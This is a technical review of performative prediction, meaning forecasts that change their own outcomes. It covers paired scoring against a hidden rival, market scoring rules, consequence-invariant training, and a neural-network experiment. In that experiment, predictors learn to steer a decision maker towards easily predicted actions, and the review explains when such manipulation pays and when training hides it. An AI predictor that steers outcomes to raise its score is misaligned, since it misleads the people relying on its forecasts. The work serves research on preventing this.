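| 0 | 0.10 | +0.08 | −0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | +0.02 | −0.0025 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.625 | +0.045 | −0.0056 |
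| 1 | 0.85 | +0.18 | −0.0225 |

Reporting 0 still makes the event easier to predict. Predictor 1's expected Brier score rises from −0.24 to −0.10, but the rival's rises from −0.24 to −0.09, so predictor 1 ends up 0.01 behind.

The last column equals what a lone predictor on LINEAR loses from divergence. The rival's answer therefore serves as a measurement of the true probability, which the organisers can't observe.

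The same argument applies to any strictly proper score, no matter how strongly the public reacts. Under the logarithmic score, for instance, predictors no longer gain by moving towards even odds when every prediction is self-fulfilling.

But the penalty for a wrong report can be tiny. On LINEAR, reporting 0.5 instead of 0.4 reduces the payment by 0.000625 on average, a sixteenth of how much the same error would reduce it if predictions didn't affect the outcome. Individual payments vary so much that it would take about 6,400 events for the average loss to reach twice its standard error. A slope closer to 1 makes the penalty even smaller.

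### Hudson's theorem and its conditions

In what Hudson calls the sequential setup, the organisers choose in advance whose report to publish, and the other predictors read it before answering in secret. Hudson proves that, for any number of predictors, if at least one fixed point exists, all the predictors name the same one in every equilibrium. If there are several fixed points, no predictor prefers one to another.

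The same reasoning applies with more than one hidden predictor. Each does best by reporting the true probability given the published number. Predictor 1 can always secure an expected score of at least zero by naming a fixed point, because its prediction is then the true probability, and no hidden answer can beat that on average.

Without a fixed point, predictor 1 must lose. In the example where the government imposes social distancing only if the forecast is above 0.5, predictor 1's best report is 0.5, the highest forecast at which the government does nothing. Many cases are then certain to occur, so the rival reports 1 and gains 0.25, and predictor 1 loses the same amount.

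The rival's answer also has to stay hidden. If it leaks and the public follows it instead of the published prediction, the rival has an incentive to manipulate. On LINEAR, it could then gain 0.08 by answering 0 to a published 0.4. Answering last also helps a rival that can use bribes or sabotage, because predictor 1 has already committed to its prediction.

### When the rival makes mistakes

The rival must also know how the public reacts, at least to the number in the newspaper. If its answer misses the true probability by e, then

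expected paired score of predictor 1 = e² − (p1 − f(p1))²

If the rival's error is the same size, e, after every report, Predictor 1 gains e² whatever it reports, so it still does best at a fixed point. If the rival makes larger errors after some reports than others, a fixed point may no longer be best.

Suppose the rival knows that the fixed point of LINEAR is 0.4 but thinks the slope is 0.4 instead of 0.75. If predictor 1 reports 1, the rival answers 0.64, while the true probability is 0.85. The rival is off by 0.21 and predictor 1 by only 0.15, so predictor 1 gains about 0.022 from a false report. It would gain nothing if the rival believed the slope was anywhere from 0.5 to 0.75. If the true slope were 0.95, however, predictor 1 could gain from a false report even if the rival believed the slope was just under 0.9.

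Adding accurate rivals reduces the problem. If one hidden predictor on LINEAR ignores the newspaper and always answers 0.4, adding eight accurate ones is enough to remove predictor 1's gain.

Only mistakes that predictor 1 knows about create this incentive. If both predictors are wrong in the same way about how the public reacts, predictor 1 expects the rival to be exactly right, so it reports what it believes is a fixed point. The published number may be wrong, but it isn't an attempt at manipulation. This is a reason to use two copies of one model, and Hudson considers differences in information less worrying when both predictors belong to the same model.

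A rival that repeats the published prediction gives predictor 1 no incentive to report honestly, because the two scores are always equal and predictor 1 earns zero whatever it reports. Copying is also a best reply whenever predictor 1 reports a fixed point, so a rival trained only against an honest predictor could learn to copy without ever being penalized for it.

### All fixed points score the same

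On TIPPING, predictor 1 earns zero whether it reports 0.1, 0.58 or 0.9, so it has no reason to prefer the report under which the bank probably survives.

This is still better than the incentive of a lone predictor. If the upper plateau were at 0.95, a lone predictor would earn 0.0425 more by announcing the panic, while a predictor with an informed rival would gain nothing by doing so.

But when the score doesn't favor one fixed point over another, a very small outside influence is enough to settle the choice. A competitor of the bank could pay predictor 1 a trivial sum to report 0.9. An AI system might report whichever fixed point its search reached first. Hudson calls the scheme a second-best solution and warns that the result could be disastrous, depending on how the predictors arrive at a fixed point. People who hear a bad outcome forecast will try to prevent it, which may make bad fixed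 points rare, but Hudson doesn't consider this argument robust. In a bank run, for example, each depositor's attempt to avoid a loss helps cause the failure.

The indifference is also exact only for a predictor that can hit a fixed point exactly. A predictor that misses by a small distance d loses about (1 − slope)² × d², so the loss is smallest where the slope is near 1. The smooth bank-run function of Oesterheld and colleagues has slopes of 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64 at its fixed points of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. A predictor with small, unavoidable errors would therefore lose least by aiming for the unstable fixed point, 0.6.

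### Measuring the divergence without a rival

If an event can be repeated, the organisers don't need a rival to measure the divergence. Boeken and colleagues estimate it from several outcomes that arose under the same forecast. If the forecast was p and the event happened in a share s of n cases, their estimate for the Brier score is

estimated divergence = (p − s)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

The first term alone would be too large on average, because s differs from the true probability by chance. The second term removes the excess. With only two outcomes, x1 and x2, the estimate simplifies to (p − x1)(p − x2).

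Suppose a predictor on LINEAR reports 0 for two similar banks, and each then fails with probability 0.1. The estimate is 1 if both fail and 0 otherwise. Both fail one time in a hundred, so the average penalty is 0.01, which equals the penalty the informed rival would have imposed. Boeken and colleagues prove that noise in the estimate doesn't weaken the result, provided the estimate is right on average.

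The repeated outcomes, which the rival scheme does not need, must also be independent once the forecast is public. This condition is hard for banks to meet. If a single panic brings down both banks or neither, x1 always equals x2 and the estimate becomes the ordinary squared error. The predictor is then scored by the Brier score again and gains by making the event more predictable.

When the estimate does work, the average penalty is zero at every fixed point, so the predictor is again indifferent between them.

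### Answering with a set

Heitzig tries to keep the predictor from choosing the fixed point. The predictor answers with a set of probabilities, and a rule chosen in advance determines which set.

The rule assumes that a reader who receives a set of probabilities may act on only part of it. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result from a reader doing so, along with the baseline, which is the probability of the event if the predictor declines to answer. The predictor reports the smallest set that meets these conditions. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that such a set exists, because enlarging a set can only add to the reactions it permits.

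If the predictor may report only intervals, the reaction function is continuous and never decreases, and announcing an interval never provokes a reaction outside the range of reactions to its individual numbers, then the reported interval runs from the baseline to a fixed point. That fixed point is the one reached by starting at the baseline and repeatedly announcing the latest true probability. On TIPPING with a baseline of 0.3, depositors would hear "between 0.1 and 0.3". With a baseline of 0.65, they would hear "between 0.65 and 0.9", and the bank would probably fail. The rule leaves the predictor no discretion, but it doesn't favor the better outcome.

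The smallest set can also leave out fixed points the person asking would want to know about. In Heitzig's example of the founder and her startup, the baseline is 0.4, and the smallest set contains the fixed point at 0.1 but not those at 0.8 and 0.9. A variant of the rule that includes all the fixed points treats them equally, but it produces the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9, which gives her very little information.

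Applying the rule takes much more knowledge than the hidden rival needs. The rival only needs to know the true probability after the one report it has read. Heitzig's predictor needs to estimate what would happen after every report it might make, including sets and no answer at all. The outcome can test only the estimate for the report it actually makes. Heitzig lists how to estimate reactions to the other reports as an open question.

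### Training without a stake in the outcome

The remaining approach is to try to build a predictor with no stake in the outcome. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggested asking an AI system for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no effect. Heitzig objects that these predictions describe the wrong world once somebody reads them. If the probability on LINEAR would be 0.3 without an announcement, the system would report 0.3, and publishing that number would make the true probability 0.325. On TIPPING, publishing the baseline of 0.65 would raise the true probability to about 0.77.

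A later design does account for the effect of publication. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) separate the predictor from the program that decides what to release. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and its target is the probability that this evidence supports. Training may not reward the predictor, or select one version over another, based on what happens when people use its answers. The designers call this consequence-invariant training.

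The predictor can still estimate the consequences of releasing a forecast, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if the system released a forecast of 0.9. The surrounding program, called a scaffold, uses these estimates to look for a number that would remain correct after its release. If it finds several, it chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted probability of harm. If it finds none, it can release the number that comes closest to remaining correct.

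On TIPPING, a scaffold that counted a bank failure as harm would release 0.1. The paired score, the divergence estimate and Heitzig's set rule include no preference against bank failures. Heitzig suggests the set rule as another possible criterion for the scaffold, though the rule produces a set and the scaffold releases a single answer.

To favour the better outcome, the designers must define what counts as harm, which Bengio and colleagues call an important and very difficult question and leave unresolved. The rival scheme needs no such definition, and it works with a predictor that optimizes only its score. This scheme instead needs training to produce a predictor with no preference about the outcome.

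Bengio and colleagues express the requirement as a symmetry, meaning that training must treat futures alike if the system's starting assumptions don't distinguish them. They concede that this symmetry is hard to verify from a system's behaviour. It also allows some kinds of steering. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the released predictions partly determine the odds of each move. The symmetry rules out a predictor that always steers the number towards a target above zero, but not one that always steers it back to zero.

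Bengio and colleagues' safety theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound is the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training. The second is a limit on how much training can increase that share. They argue that both numbers should be small, but acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly in practice.

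## When traders are scored against the previous market price

An informed rival gives the published predictor a reason to report honestly because the rival answers after the published number has taken effect. In a market, the rival's report comes first. The trader who sets the closing price has already seen that report, which can no longer change.

The payment rule for such a market comes from Hanson's *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007). A market scoring rule starts from an opening probability, which acts as the price. Anyone may replace the current price with a new one, and after the event each trader receives the score of their own price minus the score of the price they replaced. Hanson wanted to combine ordinary scoring rules, which do not lead several people to a common estimate, with betting markets, which need people willing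 to take opposite sides of a bet. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003), Hanson says the rule works as an automated market maker when there are many traders and as a simple scoring rule when there are few.

Here are three trades under the Brier score, in a market that opens at 0.5:

| Trade | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | +0.16 | −0.24 |
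| 0.7 to 0.4 | −0.27 | +0.33 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| Total | +0.09 | −0.11 |

Each payment looks like a paired score against the previous trader. If trading can't affect the event, a trader can't change the previous trader's score, which is subtracted from its own, so the usual argument for honesty applies. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), which uses the logarithmic version of the rule, notes that a risk-neutral trader that considers only the current round will trade until the price equals its belief.

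### The last trader

Suppose depositors react to the closing price. A trader who is sure to trade last has an exposure of 1, so the 1/(2w) limit is one half, and the trader can gain by leaving a fixed point whenever the slope is above that. (The calculations on LINEAR in this section are algebra on the Brier score, not published results.)

On LINEAR, the last trader is in the same position as a published predictor whose rival has already answered. If the price is at the honest 0.4, the trader gains 0.08 by moving it to 0 and 0.18 by moving it to 1. The trader's best move is to 1 if the price it finds is below about 0.467 and to 0 if the price is above that, and this move always gains at least 0.124.

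The trader needs to be fairly confident that nobody will trade after it. Suppose it moves the price from 0.4 to 0, and someone else moves it back to 0.4 before the close. The true probability is then 0.4, and the trader loses 0.16. The move is worth making only if the trader's chance of being last is above two thirds. Two thirds is also the largest safe exposure on LINEAR. Closing the market at a random moment would help, because no trader could count on being last.

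A small budget also limits the damage. Moving the price from 0.4 to 1 risks a loss of 0.84 if the event does not happen. A trader who can lose at most 0.04 can raise the price to about 0.447 and gain about 0.001. The trader still has an incentive to depart from the honest price, but has much less to gain by doing so.

### Who pays for the gains

In the table of three trades, the intermediate prices cancel out of the total because the first and second traders' scores are each added once and subtracted once. Together, the traders therefore earn the score of the closing price minus the score of the opening price, however many trades there were. A sponsor, whom Hanson calls the patron, pays this total. With a Brier score and an opening price of 0.5, the sponsor can lose at most 0.25.

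This cheap subsidy is a weakness when prices affect the event. An opening price of 0.5 works like the earlier rival that always reports one half, so a coalition of all the traders, or a single trader with the market to itself, has the same incentive as a lone predictor. On LINEAR, the coalition would close the market at 0 and collect 0.15 on average.

Two traders can reach the same result without any agreement. Suppose they trade once each, in a known order, and the market again opens at 0.5. If the first trader honestly reports 0.4, the second will move the price to 1, the true probability will be 0.85, and the first will lose 0.08. The first trader does best to lower the price to just above 0.467, the most profitable price that still leads the second to move it to 0. This price is not anyone's estimate of the event's probability. The first trader gains about 0.026 and the second about 0.124,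 which adds up to the coalition's 0.15.

Removing the subsidy changes the coalition's incentive but not the last trader's. Suppose the first trader sets the opening price and pays the later traders' winnings. The payments now sum to zero, so the group as a whole gains nothing from a more predictable event. But the last trader still receives its own score minus the previous trader's. With two traders on LINEAR, the first would open at 0.467 to minimize its loss, and the second would still move the price to 0 or 1.

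The subsidy matters more when traders forecast the results of several possible actions and a decision maker then picks one. Oesterheld points out that traders are indifferent between the actions only if the market is unsubsidised, since the opening price may be further from the truth for some actions than for others. Suppose that action A succeeds with probability 0.5 and action B with probability 0.1, and that both markets open at 0.5. A lone trader who reports honestly earns nothing, because the decision maker picks A, whose price was already right. If the trader instead falsely reports 0 for A and honestly reports 0.1 for B, the decision maker picks B, and the trader earns 0.16 for correcting its price. The lie would earn nothing if the trader were scored against a rival who had also reported 0.1 for B, with no sponsor paying for the correction.

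### When every trader is small

Oesterheld and colleagues reach a more favourable result with a different market model. Each trader reports once, and all report at the same time. Trader n has a share w_n of the capital, and the market price is the average of the reports weighted by these shares. The true probability depends on that price through a reaction function that every trader knows. Each trader is paid in proportion to a strictly proper score of its own report.

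They prove that in any equilibrium without randomised reports, a trader with little capital predicts the event accurately. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, their bound becomes

trader n's error ≤ w_n × slope × |p_n − 0.5|

where the slope is the absolute reaction slope at the market price. This is the lone predictor's error from earlier, scaled down by the trader's share. A trader with 1 per cent of the capital on LINEAR can therefore be off by at most 0.00375.

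If every trader is small enough, the market price must also be close to the true probability. The proof shows that on LINEAR, all the reports, the market price and the true probability stay within 0.01 of one another if every trader has less than 1/150 of the capital. If the slope can reach 8/3, as it does on TIPPING's steep stretch, the limit falls to about 1/1,400. These limits are stricter than necessary, and on LINEAR eleven equal traders are enough.

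However, a price can be nearly self-consistent without being close to a fixed point. With eleven equal traders on LINEAR, everyone reports 0.3625 and the true probability is about 0.372. The error is less than 0.01, but the price is almost 0.04 below the fixed point of 0.4. The more steeply the true probability reacts to the price, the further it can be from the fixed point when the error is small.

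A single large trader can make the market price less accurate. Suppose one trader has half the capital on LINEAR and a crowd of tiny traders shares the rest. In equilibrium, the large trader reports 0 and the tiny ones report 0.16. The market price is 0.08, and the true probability is 0.16. Oesterheld and colleagues observe that the market price can then be a worse forecast than the reports of individual small traders. They add that if the public started following those traders instead of the price, the model would no longer describe how the event responds.

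The example also shows a problem with one of the model's simplifications. A market scoring rule would subtract another trader's score, but Oesterheld and colleagues leave this out, saying it makes no difference to the game. That is nearly true for a tiny trader, who can barely affect the event or, through it, anyone else's score, but it is false for a trader with half the capital. If the large trader were paid its own score minus the tiny traders' average score, everyone reporting 0.4 would be an equilibrium, because the large trader's share is below the two-thirds limit.

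So the favourable result depends on averaging and small shares, and a market scoring rule guarantees neither. If the public follows the latest price, even the smallest trader has full exposure when it trades last, though its budget limits how far it can move the price. Oesterheld and colleagues also leave open whether an equilibrium exists in their model and what happens when traders report repeatedly.

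### Traders who can decide the outcome

Traders may also influence the event directly, as Alice and Bob do in the model of Chakraborty and Das. Each has a private hint about the outcome. Alice trades first under a market scoring rule, and Bob then trades with a probability that Alice knows. Afterwards both vote 0 or 1, and the contract pays the average vote. If Bob has not traded, he votes according to his hint. The design resembles an earlier experiment in which students traded on the ratings they and other students would give their instructors.

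Under the quadratic score, when Bob is likely enough to trade, Alice stops at 0.75 or 0.25 so that he gains nothing by voting against her. If Alice sets the price at 0.75 and votes 1, Bob can vote 1, move the price to 1 and earn 0.0625. He earns the same if he votes 0, which makes the average vote 0.5, and moves the price back to 0.5. At any price above 0.75, he would earn more by voting 0. Alice therefore earns 0.1875, three quarters of the total profit of 0.25, and Bob earns the rest. Under the logarithmic score, her share is about 68 per cent.

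The profit equals the whole subsidy, because the price starts at 0.5 and ends exactly at the outcome. A sponsor who judged the market by its closing price would conclude that it had worked perfectly, even though the votes need not reflect either trader's hint.

If Bob is unlikely to trade, Alice has to forecast an honest vote. Her price then equals the average vote she expects, and other people can often work out her hint from it. But this requires Bob's chance of trading to be very small. For example, if Alice thinks that Bob's hint favours the high outcome with probability 0.75, collusion is the equilibrium under the quadratic score unless his chance of trading is below about 5 per cent. If Bob happens not to trade in that collusive equilibrium, the market closes at 0.75, although the expected average vote is 0.875.

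Unlike the last trader on LINEAR, Alice doesn't need to set the final price. Chakraborty and Das note that traders who arrive after Bob and have no vote would not change what he and Alice do, because each trader's payment depends on earlier prices and the outcome, not on later prices. A random closing time would do little to prevent this kind of manipulation. But the model is a worst case, since the two traders control the outcome completely.

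Polymarket's contracts on Bitcoin's price provide field evidence, because traders could influence that price by buying or selling Bitcoin. No sponsor covered the manipulators' gains there. Dai and colleagues estimate that retail traders lost $7.6 million in the suspect periods, while professional market makers lost $0.6 million. The effect on outcomes was also visible when both sides had roughly even chances just before the close. If the late trading ran against the favourite in these cases, the underdog won 65 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent in normal periods.

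Dai and colleagues consider an innocent explanation that fits the late trading poorly, that people who had sold the contracts were trading Bitcoin to offset their risk. Late trading overturned some contracts that had been almost certain to pay. The value of such a contract hardly responds to small changes in Bitcoin's price, so its seller has little risk left to offset. Hedgers would also probably trade gradually as their risk built up, but these orders arrived in a burst at the end.

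Contracts lasting fifteen minutes followed the same settlement rule but showed little sign of manipulation. Net order flow on Binance rose by only about 7 per cent in their last ten seconds, far less than for the five-minute contracts, and prices did not reverse afterwards. Dai and colleagues attribute the difference to the longer period of ordinary trading, which more often moves the price too far from the threshold for a last-second push to change the result.

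## An experiment with networks trained against each other

Hudson also tested the paired score by training small neural networks on it. The networks forecast what would happen after each available action. A decision maker then picked one action, and only the forecasts for that action were scored. Hudson had proved that two predictors who know the truth gain nothing by steering the choice in this setting. But the networks started with no information about the outcomes, so it was unclear whether training would make their forecasts honest.

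### The artificial world

Eight numbers describe the context of each decision. The decision maker has eight possible actions, and each can lead to any of eight outcomes. A separate neural network with random weights determines the true probability of each outcome, given the context and the action. The predictor has to learn these probabilities.

The decision maker has randomly generated preferences and chooses by softmax, a rule that gives every action some chance but favours those with higher expected utility. When two predictors disagree about an action, the decision maker uses the more favourable forecast. Softmax makes the choice respond smoothly to the forecasts. If the decision maker always took the action with the highest expected utility, a tiny change in a forecast would almost never change the choice, so a network trained in small steps would not learn to influence the choice.

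Training moves a network's weights along the gradient, the direction in which a small change improves the score, here a logarithmic one, fastest. Ordinary training treats the outcome as fixed, but Hudson included the forecasts' effect on the decision maker's choice when computing the gradient. The network could then improve its score either by forecasting better or by steering the decision maker towards actions whose outcomes were easier to forecast.

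Developers would not normally train a model this way, and Hudson chose it as the simplest way to produce manipulation in a toy model. Hudson lists four ways manipulation could arise without such training. A model might search for high-scoring predictions, or developers or markets might select the models that score best. A model trained only on past data might later make predictions about a world it can influence. Developers might also build powerful models by a method that doesn't use gradients.

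### What a lone predictor learns

A version with two actions and the Brier score shows how steering enters the gradient. Its numbers are calculated by algebra, not taken from the experiment. Suppose action A succeeds with probability 0.5 and action B with probability 0.1, and the decision maker values a success at 10 units of utility. If the predictor is honest, the decision maker picks A 98 per cent of the time under softmax.

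The gradient for the report on A has two parts:

chance of A × change in the score on A

\+ (score on A − score on B) × change in the chance of A

The first part rewards accuracy and the second rewards steering the decision maker. An honest forecast scores −0.25 on A and −0.09 on B, so the predictor scores higher on average if the decision maker picks A less often. The table shows both parts for several reports on A, with the report on B held at 0.1. A positive number means training raises the report on A.

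| Report on A | Pull from accuracy | Pull from steering | Total for a lone predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 0.4 | +0.19 | −0.08 | +0.11 |
| 0.2 | +0.44 | −0.49 | −0.05 |
| 0.1 | +0.40 | −0.80 | −0.40 |

At 0.4, the incentive to be accurate still outweighs the incentive to steer, and training corrects most of the error, but at 0.2 and below the incentive to steer is stronger, and training makes a bad forecast worse. Hudson describes the same process in the full experiment, where the less accurate the network's forecast for an action is, the more the network gains if nobody takes that action.

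The report on B changes too. Overstating B lowers the predictor's score only slightly when the decision maker rarely picks B. If both reports can vary, the predictor's best reports are 0 for A and about 0.25 for B. The decision maker then picks A only 8 per cent of the time, and the predictor's expected score rises from −0.247 to −0.142.

### Why an identical copy removes the steering

Hudson built the rival in two ways. In the "exact" version, the rival is a copy of the network that makes identical predictions at every step of training. The copy is frozen, meaning that the gradient calculation treats its score as a constant.

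Under the paired score, the two scores in the steering part become score gaps:

chance of A × change in the score on A

\+ (score gap on A − score gap on B) × change in the chance of A

Each gap is the network's score on that action minus the copy's. Because the network and its copy make the same predictions, both gaps are zero, and so is the steering part, however strongly the decision maker reacts and however wrong the predictions are. Only the accuracy column in the table remains, and it always points towards the truth.

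A programmer could get the same gradient without a rival by cutting the path that runs through the decision maker's choice. They would use a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a quantity as fixed when calculating the gradient. Hudson already noted in the 2024 version of the paper that an exact copy and a cut path give nearly identical gradients.

In the second version, one network makes two slightly different predictions through dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units during training. Each prediction uses a different random selection of units, called a mask, and gets its own update while the other prediction is held fixed. On the project's grant page, Manifund's *Avoiding incentives for performative prediction in AI*, Hudson points out that this avoids training a second model. Hudson applied dropout to every network in the experiment, so dropout alone can't explain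 the differences between training methods.

### Preventing manipulation

In the first experiment, Hudson used two measures of accuracy to compare both paired versions with a network trained alone. One measure weights each action by how likely the decision maker is to take it, and the other weights all eight actions equally.

The lone network did best on the first measure, because it steered the decision maker towards predictable actions. It improved on the second measure at first, then got sharply worse at about the point where the decision maker's utility stopped rising. Both paired versions kept improving on both measures, and the decision maker's utility kept rising. Their differences from the lone network were statistically significant. Hudson graphs the results but does not give the sizes of these differences in the text.

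Anyone who checked only the forecasts for the actions taken would have preferred the manipulative network. Hudson could see the problem because the true probabilities in the artificial world were also known for the actions not taken. A hospital or a central bank has no record of what would have happened had it acted differently.

The paired networks also scored slightly better on the first measure than on the second. Hudson attributes this to the environment, where the actions the decision maker preferred tended to have more predictable outcomes.

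### Removing manipulation after a network has learned it

The second experiment began with a network that already manipulated the decision maker. Hudson retrained it with the exact copy, with the dropout pair, or alone after cutting the path through the decision maker's choice. The last method resembles training on historical data, which a prediction can no longer affect.

The exact copy and the cut path performed similarly, as expected from their gradients. The dropout pair removed the manipulation faster, levelled off at a higher accuracy and gave the decision maker more utility. Its advantage was statistically significant over the cut path but not over the exact copy. Since those two methods are nearly the same, the evidence that dropout helps is weaker than it would appear from the comparison with the cut path alone.

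Hudson speculates that small differences between the predictions help training get "un-stuck". In the two-action example, a network that has learned to report 0 for A and 0.25 for B is nearly stuck. Training corrects the report on A in proportion to how often the decision maker picks A, which is now 8 per cent of the time. The pull towards the truth is only 0.08, compared with 0.98 if the decision maker still picked A 98 per cent of the time.

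Suppose dropout produces reports of 0 and 0.05 for A, while both reports on B stay at 0.25. The second predictor is more accurate on A, so it would outscore the first if the decision maker picked A. Raising its report makes that choice more likely and also makes the report more honest. The incentive to steer the decision adds 0.05 to an accuracy incentive of 0.11.

The 2024 version gave a different guess, that the dropout pair led the decision maker to try a wider range of actions. The example is also consistent with this. Because the decision maker believes the more favourable report, the chance of A rises from 8 to 12 per cent, so training corrects the forecasts for A more often.

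Both explanations depend on the decision maker believing the more favourable forecast. If the decision maker averaged the forecasts instead, the more accurate predictor would still gain by making A more likely, but its rival would gain just as much by making A less likely. Since one network produces both predictions, these incentives would largely cancel. Hudson tried averaging as a robustness check and reports no major change. If the advantage of dropout survived that check, something else must contribute to it.

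### Other checks

Hudson also replaced the logarithmic score with the Brier score, used more than two predictors, and first trained the network on historical data. None of this changed the results much.

In another check, the paired score still worked when the decision maker gave a positive chance only to actions with above-median expected utility. An older remedy needs no rival, but it doesn't cover the half of the actions that have no chance here. It divides the score by the probability with which the decision maker picked the action. If every action has some chance, the expected score is then the sum of the scores on all actions, which steering cannot change. Hudson objects that the decision maker must know the exact probabilities and be willing to take terrible actions occasionally, and that rare actions require enormous amounts of training data. The main comparisons did not include this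 remedy, so they don't show whether the paired score would beat it under softmax.

Hudson's finding that different information caused no dishonesty comes from the dropout pair, which is a mild test. Both masked versions of the network receive the same context, and their errors are random, so neither has a lasting advantage that the network could learn to exploit. If a predictor could learn that its rival always misjudges one particular action, it would have a much clearer incentive to steer the decision maker towards that action.

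### Gains that an exact copy cannot detect

In Hudson's experiment, the forecasts affected outcomes only through the choice of action. If a published prediction affected the event directly, scoring the predictor against an exact copy of itself would still remove the part of the gradient that comes from steering the outcome, but honest prediction might not be an equilibrium.

On LINEAR, when the public sees only predictor 1's report, honest reports of 0.4 are not an equilibrium, because predictor 1 gains by moving to 1. If training nudges predictor 1 to 0.41 while its rival stays at 0.4, the gradient is +0.01 and pushes predictor 1 further away. But if the rival is an exact copy, it moves to 0.41 as well. The steering part is then zero, the gradient is −0.005, and training returns the network to 0.4. Predictor 1 gains from leaving the fixed point only when the two reports differ, which never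 happens with an exact copy.

Training would therefore settle on a fixed point that a strategic predictor would deviate from. In *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson prove a matching result for a single predictor trained without gradients through its effect on the outcome. Under mild smoothness conditions, small enough training steps lead from any nearby starting point to a fixed point where the reaction slope is below 1. On TIPPING, a network that started below 0.58 would end at 0.1 and one that started above 0.58 would end at 0.9, so the initial weights would determine whether the bank probably survives.

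Training can't detect these gains, which helps a developer who only wants self-consistent predictions. But this protection comes from the training method, and the score itself still rewards moving away from 0.4. A network that had learned to search for high-scoring reports could find the move to 1, even though small training steps against an exact copy would never reveal it.

Selection could also bring the incentive back. Treutlein and Hudson warn that a search over training methods, judged by their total score, would favour methods that exploit their influence on the outcome. The paired score can't prevent this if the rival is an exact copy, because every network ties with its own copy. The developer then needs another measure to rank networks, and ordinary accuracy would favour the manipulative ones. The consequence-invariant training that Bengio and colleagues propose would rule out this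 kind of selection.

A dropout pair might respond to the gains that an exact copy misses, because its two reports differ. If the reports were 0.41 and 0.40, and the public saw only the first, the gradient would push the first away from 0.4. It's unclear what the network would learn from many such pushes in random directions, since the same weights produce both reports.

### What nobody has tested yet

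The evidence comes from one small synthetic environment. The two predictors were the same network, so they were always equally capable, and neither was designed to have more influence over the decision maker. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about a well-known forecaster paired with an obscure one, a strong model paired with a weak one, or a public that reacts directly to a published number.

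No replication or larger test appears to have been published as of December 2026. Later work on the problem, such as that of Boeken and colleagues, has been theoretical. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) lists zero-sum competition among the ways to keep a forecast informative when it influences which action someone takes. Hudson would like the experiment repeated in a more complex environment, preferably with real-world data, but has expressed doubt that larger experiments on current models would reveal much about systems that pursue goals.
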